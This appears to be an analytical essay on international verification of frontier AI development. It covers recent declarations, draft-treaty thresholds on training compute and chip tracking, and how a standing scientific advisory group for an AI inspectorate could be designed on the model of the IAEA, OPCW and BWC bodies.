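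Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio chairs it too. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each with contributions from around 100 experts. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers.

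The report has a narrower scope than the UN panel's and concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. It has similar limits. The writers summarise scientific evidence without recommending particular policies, they have no right to see company secrets, and they do not advise an inspectorate. They can record how reliable a safety test appears to be in published studies, but nobody has to change the test as a result.

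### The call for an international institution

On the day the UN panel published its brief, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint declaration with other leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Many reports, including dpa-AFX's, referred to 22 countries. The declaration stayed open for signature, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

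The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

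The declaration is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that it does not set up an agency or specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. The absence of the United States and China matters most. The UN panel's preliminary report cites estimates that the United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%. The signatories therefore have at most a tenth of it, and inspections limited to them would miss nearly everything an inspectorate would want to see.

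Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to Enikos' *AI*, which relays his interview with Politico. But he wanted to leave the form open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea.

The clearest follow-up came in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They cited the September call and named verification among the areas that urgently needed tangible results. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and a shared repository. Developers promised mechanisms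 for shutting down their models, including during training.

They did not create a verification body. On incident reporting, they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what it could cover. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. That criticism is fair where inspections are concerned, since independent evaluators would get access only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice. The United States and China were again absent.

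On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They agreed to set up working groups on supply chains and security, among other subjects. Knowing where chips come from and where they go would help a future inspectorate, but the agreement concerns the security of supply, not checks on what its members do with AI.

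### What a verification body would check

Researchers have developed verification proposals much further than governments have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to check large-scale AI development and deployment, meaning work that uses thousands of high-end chips, while keeping its details confidential. It identifies six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested, and the system would need guardrails against abuse.

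A simple calculation shows why several layers help. Suppose that each of the six has a 40% chance of detecting a violation. If they are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%.

If a state finds one trick that defeats all three chip-based layers, they count as a single layer, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. The 40% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figures. The IAEA similarly could not calculate how much its cameras and seals added to the probability of detection.

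*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more complete plan, consisting of a draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped large training runs and some AI research, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, but the draft is still useful because it shows what inspectors would have to do.

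The coalition would start by tracking chips. Advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so new chips could be tracked from the factory. Finding existing chips would be harder, and would take sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, whistleblowers and monitoring of electricity use. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

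At the data centres, inspectors would first have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant features on the chips will eventually show which, but until then inspectors would need continuing physical access.

The rules for training runs depend on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned and runs below 10²² FLOP would be free of oversight. For runs in between, a state would have to report each one in advance and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The inspectors could not take data away. The coalition's staff could ask for copies of the model during training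 and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

Inspectors could compare a declaration with what the hardware could do. One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the treaty uses for counting, so a thousand of them running for ten days could perform at most about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the state declared a run of 10²³ FLOP in that time, most of the capacity would be unexplained. The chips might have been idle, running existing models, or training something else. Inspectors would then need other evidence, as they do when a reprocessing plant cannot account for some of its plutonium.

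The call that Stubb and Støre launched refers to capability thresholds. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they limit computing operations, which are easier to count in advance. Limits on computing cannot stop researchers from finding methods that need less of it, so their proposed treaty also restricts research. To check those restrictions, the coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence. It would have to watch thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people, which governments would probably find the hardest part to accept.

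### Who could revise the numbers

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. Two short calculations show why someone would have to keep reviewing them.

The first check compares the limits with each other. Sixteen H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running continuously, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster is not a practical way around the ban. But they would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a state must report a run, in just over a week. Because the chips need not be in a monitored facility, the coalition would depend on honest reporting or informants to learn of runs a little above that level. The drafters may think this risk acceptable. US officials skipped this kind of check when they proposed detection goals in 1977, and a new inspectorate could easily repeat the mistake.

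The second concerns time, because a fixed limit would become steadily weaker unless the ban on research worked. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing required by a factor of about seven on its own.

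Decisions about changes would involve two organs. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. It would appoint, and could recall, a Director-General to run the staff, called the Coalition Technical Body.

| Rule | Value in the draft | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Technical Body, subject to veto; Director-General alone for 30 days if urgent |
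| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10²³ FLOP | The same |
| Reporting and approval of training | Above 10²² FLOP | The same |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 H100s or the equivalent | The same |
| Boundaries of restricted research | Defined in a separate article | Director-General alone for 30 days if urgent; then the Council |
| List of approved training techniques | To be drawn up | Technical Body, subject to veto |
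| Exemptions, for example for medical technology | Case by case | Director-General, subject to veto |

In the ordinary procedure, the Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection methods, and either Council member can veto them. It is not entirely clear whether a change takes effect unless someone objects or only after the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the staff can decide quickly but that their decisions must survive a veto, which suggests that a change takes effect unless someone objects.

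Under the urgent procedure, the Director-General can immediately change a threshold, the cluster size or the limits on research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, which requires both countries to agree. Suppose researchers discover a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing. The Director-General could lower the computing threshold that day, but either government could restore the old one a month later by withholding its consent. The article on the coalition's institutions does not specify whether the Director-General could then reissue the change.

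This procedure is much faster than amending a safeguards agreement or the OPCW's Schedules, but it gives more power to individual governments. The IAEA could adopt SAGSI's detection goals as guidelines without a vote, and no member state could veto them.

Scher and colleagues expect relevant experts to review their draft agreement before governments adopt it, but its first four articles, which cover purpose, definitions, institutions and training limits, give outside experts no role after that. The Technical Body would have a division for technical reviews, but the division's members would be staff under the Director-General, who can create and disband divisions. The Council may invite other states to its discussions and could presumably hear from scientists too, but these articles don't require it to.

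## Whether an AI verification body needs a standing expert group, and how it could be built

An AI inspectorate would employ its own scientists, and so would the governments behind it. Outside experts would add cost and delay, so they would have to offer something those scientists cannot. Wasil and colleagues leave how to bring technical expertise into governing bodies to future research, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on its own technical staff. Neither team argues against an outside group, so the case against one has to draw mainly on the experience of the IAEA and the OPCW.

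### What outside experts would add

Under the draft treaty, staff would trace chips, check what the chips are computing and enforce limits on research. Few people could do all of this. An inspector reading the code of a training run, for instance, would have to recognise a method that is not on the approved list, perhaps one that nobody has published. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. An inspectorate could hire some of them, but they would begin to fall behind once they stopped doing research, whereas members of an outside group would keep their research jobs.

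Security features on the chips could also eventually replace some of the inspectors' visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing features that could withstand a capable state that cheats but fears exposure, and they know of no significant progress since that estimate. Someone would then have to judge whether the features were good enough to replace visits. Outside experts would have less reason to approve them too soon than the secretariat, which would save money, or the companies, which would have fewer inspections.

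Thresholds need a justification that governments will accept. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. Nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so the limit could as easily have been 3 × 10²⁴. A government that has to enforce the limit on its own companies will want better grounds than the opinion of the inspectorate's staff. SAGSI's detection goals also rested on judgement, but they came from a group that no single government controlled.

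States that have no experts of their own also need a reason to trust the checks. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends an independent scientific body for that treaty, partly because sharing its advice among member states could build trust. The need for such trust would be greater under an AI treaty led by the United States and China. The other members would accept limits and inspections without a seat on the Executive Council, and an expert group might be their only chance to examine the methods. But an expert group does not always build this trust. SAGSI works in secret, so only the few states with a member in the group gain it.

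### The case against

The United States and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear arms treaties without a comparable group. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a joint commission settled disputes about compliance. Wasil and colleagues describe its members as diplomats, military officials and technical experts from the two governments, who met confidentially several times a year and decided by consensus. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports no known major failure of the strongest systems of this kind. An AI agreement between only the United States and China could work the same way.

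But the arms treaties limited missiles and warheads, which change slowly, and each side had satellites to check the other. An AI agreement would cover software that changes every month, and would eventually include states with little capacity to check anything themselves. A joint commission also works only if both governments attend. Russia met the United States in the commission for New START, the successor treaty, in October 2021 but had not done so again by January 2023. It suspended its participation in the treaty the next month.

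A more serious difficulty is that most of the expertise is in a few companies in two countries. A group independent of those companies might know too little, but people who know enough might have a stake in its conclusions. The OPCW faces a milder version of this problem and recruits from the chemical industry anyway. Most questions about inspection methods do not require experience of building the largest models. Many countries have hardware engineers who can judge whether someone has tampered with a chip and statisticians who can work out how many sites to visit.

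Thresholds are harder, because the evidence on how fast algorithms improve is partly secret. Under the draft treaty, the inspectorate's staff would examine every medium-sized training run, and Scher and colleagues expect this to keep them "(somewhat) up to date" with new algorithms. The experts could then use the inspectorate's measurements and rely less on what companies chose to tell them.

Members might also learn how the checks work and tell the people being checked. Many of SAGSI's members have worked for authorities that the IAEA inspects, so the risk is not new. How much harm a leak would do depends on the check. The IAEA has published its 8 kg figure for decades, and a state that knows the figure still cannot remove a fuel assembly without changing the count. Unannounced visits work even if everyone knows the rule for choosing dates, as long as the choice is random. A list of the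 patterns that software treats as suspicious would help a cheat a great deal, so few people should see it.

Companies and governments would have the opposite worry, that experts might leave with their secrets. Baker thinks such concerns would be manageable if researchers first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He also warns that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI, which they tend to treat as a lower priority. An expert group with wide access would add to that burden.

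Other bodies could do part of the work:

| Alternative | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| In-house scientists | Know the inspectors' problems and can see confidential data | Report to the person whose methods they would have to criticise |
| Contracted evaluators | Can test a model or a device quickly | The inspectorate chooses the question and decides on the next contract |
| The UN scientific panel | Has members from 37 countries and chooses the subjects of its briefs | May not prescribe policy and has no access to confidential records |

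The scientists and contractors would be needed with or without a standing group, and they would do most of the testing. The group could check their conclusions, as the OPCW's AI group proposed for claims about detection software, and it could be small if the scientists and contractors did their work well. But the table leaves uncovered the task of telling the head of the inspectorate and its member states that a method in use no longer works. Staff can say so privately, but they may face repercussions, and contractors have a similar reason for caution.

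### A threshold that loses its meaning

Advice that arrives too late is the strongest objection, and its force depends on how fast AI changes. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after *t* months a run of fixed size is worth

3^(*t*/12)

times as much as it was at the start. Over 20 months, roughly the time the OPCW's AI group took, the factor is about 6.2.

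Suppose an accord sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and someone asks a similar group to review it on the first day. By the time the group reports, a company could legally train a model that would have needed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the accord began, which is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ DeepSeek used for R1. The limit would have to fall to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to be as strict as it was at first.

The rate is uncertain. It comes from a study of past progress in language models, and Scher and colleagues give no margin of error. They also note that progress can be much faster than the average, as it was with the transformer. Their treaty would restrict research to slow progress, but nobody can say by how much. The next table therefore includes a slower rate and a faster one, chosen only to show how much the results depend on the rate. Each row uses the pace of an actual or proposed body.

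| Pace of advice | Delay | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW's AI group | 20 months | 3.2 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Annual cycle proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention | 12 months | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| SAGSI's 1993 report | 7 months | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident | 2 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The figures are the factors by which a run at the limit has grown in value by the time the advice arrives, before any government has acted on it. A two-month delay does little harm even at the fastest rate, but a 20-month delay does a lot of harm at any rate above twofold.

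Baker wrote in 2023 that a computing threshold should ideally keep covering risky development as algorithms improve, but he did not say who should adjust it. The accord could use a formula, such as cutting the threshold by a factor of three each year, which would let companies plan years ahead. But if algorithms improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be about three times too high after 20 months, and if they improved twofold, it would be about two times too low. A formula would also miss a sudden advance like the transformer, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

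A formula would cause more trouble with the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues note that this limit, too, would have to fall threefold each year to give the same protection. After 20 months it would be below three chips, and after about two and a half years a single H100 would exceed it. They think it is feasible to find data centres with 10,000 chips, but expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The formula would therefore soon set a limit that inspectors could not enforce. Governments would then have to choose between keeping an unenforceable rule, searching more intrusively and limiting research more tightly. That choice is political, though experts could set out the consequences of each option.

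Delegated authority, such as the Director-General's 30-day power in the draft, can respond to a sudden advance in a way that a formula cannot. Its weakness is that both Council members have to approve the change at the end of the month. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to its control lists. With only two members, the Council could deadlock even more easily.

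An expert group would be most useful during those 30 days. The Director-General could lower the limit on the first day and send the evidence to a few members with security clearance. They would have three weeks to advise whether it justified keeping the lower limit until a full study was ready. The Council would then have an outside opinion when it decided. A government could still refuse, but it would have to reject its own experts' advice as well as the secretariat's. The group would also protect companies against a Director-General who acted on a false alarm.

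Three weeks is much less time than either existing board has taken on a question of this size. It would be possible only if members were already appointed and cleared, and if the staff had been measuring algorithmic progress all along. A standing group can meet these conditions, whereas a new panel would still be recruiting. The accord could add a safety margin by setting the first limit well below the level that worries experts. A sixfold margin would cover 20 months of delay at the threefold rate, but the lower limit would also ban many harmless runs.

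### Two newer designs

Governments have recently designed two advisory groups with the OPCW's board in mind. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans nuclear weapons for its members, none of which has any. The members created a Scientific Advisory Group at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. *Institutionalizing scientific and technical advice for the effective implementation of the Treaty* (TPNW Meeting of States Parties, 2022) sets out the group's terms of reference, which allow up to 15 unpaid members, who serve as individuals. The treaty has no inspectorate of its own, so the group's work on verification concerns how states might one day confirm that a nuclear programme has ended.

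The other design is still under negotiation. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no inspectors, and talks on adding legally binding measures collapsed in 2001. In 2022 its members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, partly by proposing a way to review new science. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a text by the group's chair, proposes a mechanism with three parts. A Review Group, to which every state could send one expert, would survey each topic broadly. A Reporting Committee of 25 would turn the survey into findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of at most 15 people, including outsiders, would study narrower subjects.

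The working group has missed several chances to finish. Richard Guthrie's *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that its December 2025 session ended without a final report. Two months later the delegates changed the committee's size to "up to 25". *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records that in August 2026 they agreed that states would receive a report every year and that the five-yearly Review Conference would receive a compilation. The chair postponed two disputes that affect the science mechanism, one over the role of consensus and the other over the role of the annual meeting of states.

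By the end of that session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). None of it is binding until the delegates accept the whole text. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement in December. The last session is due from 7 to 11 December, according to *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention tenth session*, a notice from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. As of mid-November 2026, the mechanism did not exist, and it would still need approval from a conference of the member states, due to meet in 2027.

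### Who may ask the question

The OPCW's board can assess an inspection method only if the Director-General asks, while SAGSI can propose its own subjects. The TPNW Meeting of States Parties combined the two approaches. Its group can give advice on its own recommendation, but it can judge a method for implementing the treaty only when the member states, rather than the head of an organisation, direct it to. In the draft for the biological treaty, the Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and members could add agenda items within their mandate.

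None of these rules would suit an AI inspectorate if copied exactly. If the Director-General had to request each study, he could avoid a review of his own methods. If the member states had to agree on each theme, one government could block study of an awkward threshold. An advance in algorithms may come with little warning, and outside researchers may well notice it before the staff do. The group should therefore be able to start a study of any verification method, while the Director-General and the member states could also request studies and set deadlines for them. The accord could limit how many studies the group starts each year so that it does not take on too much.

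Guthrie gives another reason for letting experts influence the question. In CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), he criticises the idea that policymakers ask, experts answer and policymakers then act. How a question is framed can strongly influence the advice, and experts may know something relevant that the questioner does not. For example, a Council might ask whether 10²⁴ FLOP is still the right limit when the experts can see that companies are improving models by methods the limit does not count. The experts should be able to say so before they answer.

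### Who reads the answer

Governments can read the OPCW board's reports but not SAGSI's, although both groups formally report to the head of their organisation. The ban-treaty group sends an annual report to the president of the members' meeting, who circulates it to the states, and the biological mechanism would also report to states. Neither treaty has an inspectorate whose head could receive the reports first, so they are weaker precedents for reporting to states than they seem.

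An AI inspectorate's expert group should probably send each report to the inspectorate's head and to all member states on the same day, with sensitive details in a separate annex. The head would lose the chance to prepare a response before governments saw the criticism. Governments might also pressure their own nationals in the group. The group can reduce this by not recording who held which view, provided the report includes the disagreements. The BWC Working Group draft requires reports to include "different and any minority views", which is firmer than the OPCW's "as appropriate".

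Publishing the report raises a problem that SAGSI did not have with its 8 kg figure. Suppose the group recommends a lower limit because researchers have found a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing. Describing the method in the public report would spread the technique the accord was meant to contain. The report could instead give the new limit, the size of the effect and the group's level of confidence, and leave the method in the annex. Companies could not check the reasoning themselves, so the experts' reputation would matter more than it does for most of the OPCW board's advice.

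Other reports need less protection. Governments and companies have to understand a threshold to comply with it, so the group's methods for counting operations and comparing chips should be public. Advice on how inspectors choose sites could also be public in general terms. Readers also need to know what kind of report they are reading. CBW Events reported in February that delegates at the biological weapons talks argued over "substantive" and "factual" reports without clearly defining either. An accord could avoid that argument by requiring every report to list its recommendations separately and name the body that has to act on each.

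### Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

States nominate the candidates in all of these designs, but the designs differ in who appoints them. The heads of the IAEA and the OPCW choose their own advisers. In the ban treaty the president of the members' meeting appoints them, and in the chair's draft for the biological treaty the Review Conference would do so. A head who appoints the people reviewing his own methods can pick lenient ones, while appointment by governments can turn into bargaining over seats. An AI accord could combine the two by letting the head propose a list that the member states accept or reject as a whole. Delegates at the biological weapons talks were moving towards something similar in February, with the chair of the mechanism drawing up the list.

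Two membership rules in the newer designs would be mistakes in an AI accord. The ban treaty's terms give preference to people who support its aims and require nominees to write a statement on the impact they hope to have. Advice from a group of supporters would carry little weight with a government that doubted the threshold. The draft for the biological treaty admits only citizens of member states. Under an AI treaty, the same rule could exclude engineers from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect Taiwan to follow the treaty without formally joining, through a special arrangement like the one it has for IAEA inspections.

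Money creates sharper conflicts of interest in AI than in most treaty science, since a member may own shares whose value depends on where a limit is set. The OPCW's rules require disclosure and let the Director-General ask a member to step aside, but the ban treaty's terms contain no rule on conflicts of interest. At the August talks on the biological treaty, delegates asked what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict and whether the state that nominated the expert was also at fault, but they did not settle this, according to CBW Events. Guthrie, who has served on advisory committees, said experts take declarations seriously because a false one could damage their reputation and future funding.

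Reputation may not be enough when large sums are at stake. A stricter rule would bar current employees and shareholders of regulated companies from membership and invite them to give evidence instead. The OPCW's AI group heard 13 invited experts in this way. The drawback is that some of the best-informed people would not help draft the advice. A milder rule would let them join but exclude them from work on thresholds. There is a precedent in another part of the BWC Working Group draft, under which a member of the committee that allocates cooperation funds should sit out the discussion of a project from their own country. An AI group could extend this to inspections of a member's own country or employer.

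Members also need to serve long enough to remember earlier advice, but not indefinitely. Under the draft for the biological treaty, most members would serve three years, renewable once, and some of the first members, chosen by lot, would leave after two so that the whole group would not change at once. This would help an AI group that had to respond quickly to a threshold change. When a member resigned, the state that nominated the expert might want to choose the successor. Many delegations resisted this at the February talks because it would make experts look like government representatives.

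### A duty to reply

No rule requires the OPCW's Director-General to answer his board, and his written replies have become less regular. The ban treaty does not require its members to answer their group either. Advice can therefore go unused without anyone rejecting it, as happened for years with the OPCW board's proposal on remote monitoring.

A duty to reply is easy to write into an accord. The head of the inspectorate could have 30 days to accept each recommendation, reject it with reasons, or explain who has to decide and when. At the threefold rate, a limit loses only about a tenth of its strictness in 30 days. If member states have to decide, the recommendation should automatically go on the agenda of their next meeting, so that any government opposed to it would have to say so. The secretariat could track the outcomes with the kind of software the OPCW's auditors use for their own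 recommendations.

If the head has to explain publicly every refusal to follow a recommendation, the staff may press the experts to drop awkward recommendations before the report is final. The experts might also start making easy recommendations to have a good record. Both problems already exist to some extent at the OPCW, where staff and board talk while the board prepares its advice, but those conversations also make the advice practical. Publishing the original questions alongside the recommendations and replies would at least let outsiders see when an answer had avoided the question. For confidential advice, the head could publish a list with the subject, date and status of each item.

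### Small groups with access to secrets

Some questions need evidence that twenty people should not see. Suppose that each member has a 2% chance in a given year of passing a secret on, by carelessness or on purpose, and that the members act independently. With 20 members, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If each person who sees a secret independently has a 2% chance of passing it on, the chance of a leak is about 33% with 20 people and 10% with five. The 2% is invented, but cutting the group from 20 to five lowers the risk about as much as keeping all 20 and reducing each person's chance of leaking to a quarter.

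The OPCW already has secrecy agreements for its board members. An AI group could go further and appoint a few members for each sensitive subject, who would examine the evidence where it is kept. They could follow the draft treaty's rules for inspectors, which provide for supervised access to data, a log of who has seen what, and a ban on taking storage devices away. They would then tell the full group whether a method works and how confident they are, without explaining how someone might defeat it.

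The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's security checks on experts. Each could instead be allowed to reject a limited number of candidates for a particular subject. Without a limit, either government could block everyone from reviewing a method it wanted to protect. Members without clearance, and most states, would have to take the conclusions partly on trust. Trust would be easier if at least one cleared member came from a country without a large AI industry, which would have less to gain from weak verification.

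### Money, duration and an early start

The OPCW's regular budget pays for one board meeting a year, and its working groups usually depend on donors. The chair's draft for the biological treaty is more generous, providing for ten days of meetings a year and three new staff posts paid for by all members. The ban treaty's advisory group needs the states' approval or voluntary gifts to meet in person. Mexico's *Review process of the mandate and terms of reference* (2025), a proposal to the treaty's third meeting of members, listed the group's financing and sustainability among the subjects to review. For AI, the obvious private donors would be the companies under inspection, so the group would need a budget from member states from the start.

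Both newer designs also have mandates that expire unless renewed. The ban-treaty group's mandate runs until the treaty's first Review Conference, which decides whether to renew it. A United Nations transcript of the August session on the biological treaty includes a similar clause for the science mechanism. Regular review is sensible for a new body, but where states decide by consensus, one of them can end the group by refusing to renew it. Under the BWC Working Group draft, the treaty's small support office would continue to work unless the member states decided otherwise, and each Review Conference would still examine its performance. An AI accord could give its expert group the same protection.

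Governments could start before there is a treaty. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and he recommends beginning with an incomplete system for AI whose gaps states could close quickly once they had the will. That first system could include a small expert group. The group could check whether proposed thresholds are consistent with one another, which nobody did for Washington's detection goals in 1977. It could also observe trials in states that volunteer their data centres, as Sweden and Canada did with their nuclear sites in the 1990s.

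How governments create the group also affects how soon it can start work. The IAEA's Director General set up SAGSI by his own decision, and the ban treaty's members wanted their group to meet within three months. The biological treaty's members asked for a science mechanism in 2022 and will have one in 2027 at the earliest. Over a five-year wait, a fixed limit on computing would become about 240 times weaker at the threefold yearly rate. An AI treaty could avoid that wait by requiring its Director-General to appoint the first members within a few months, on provisional terms that states could amend later.
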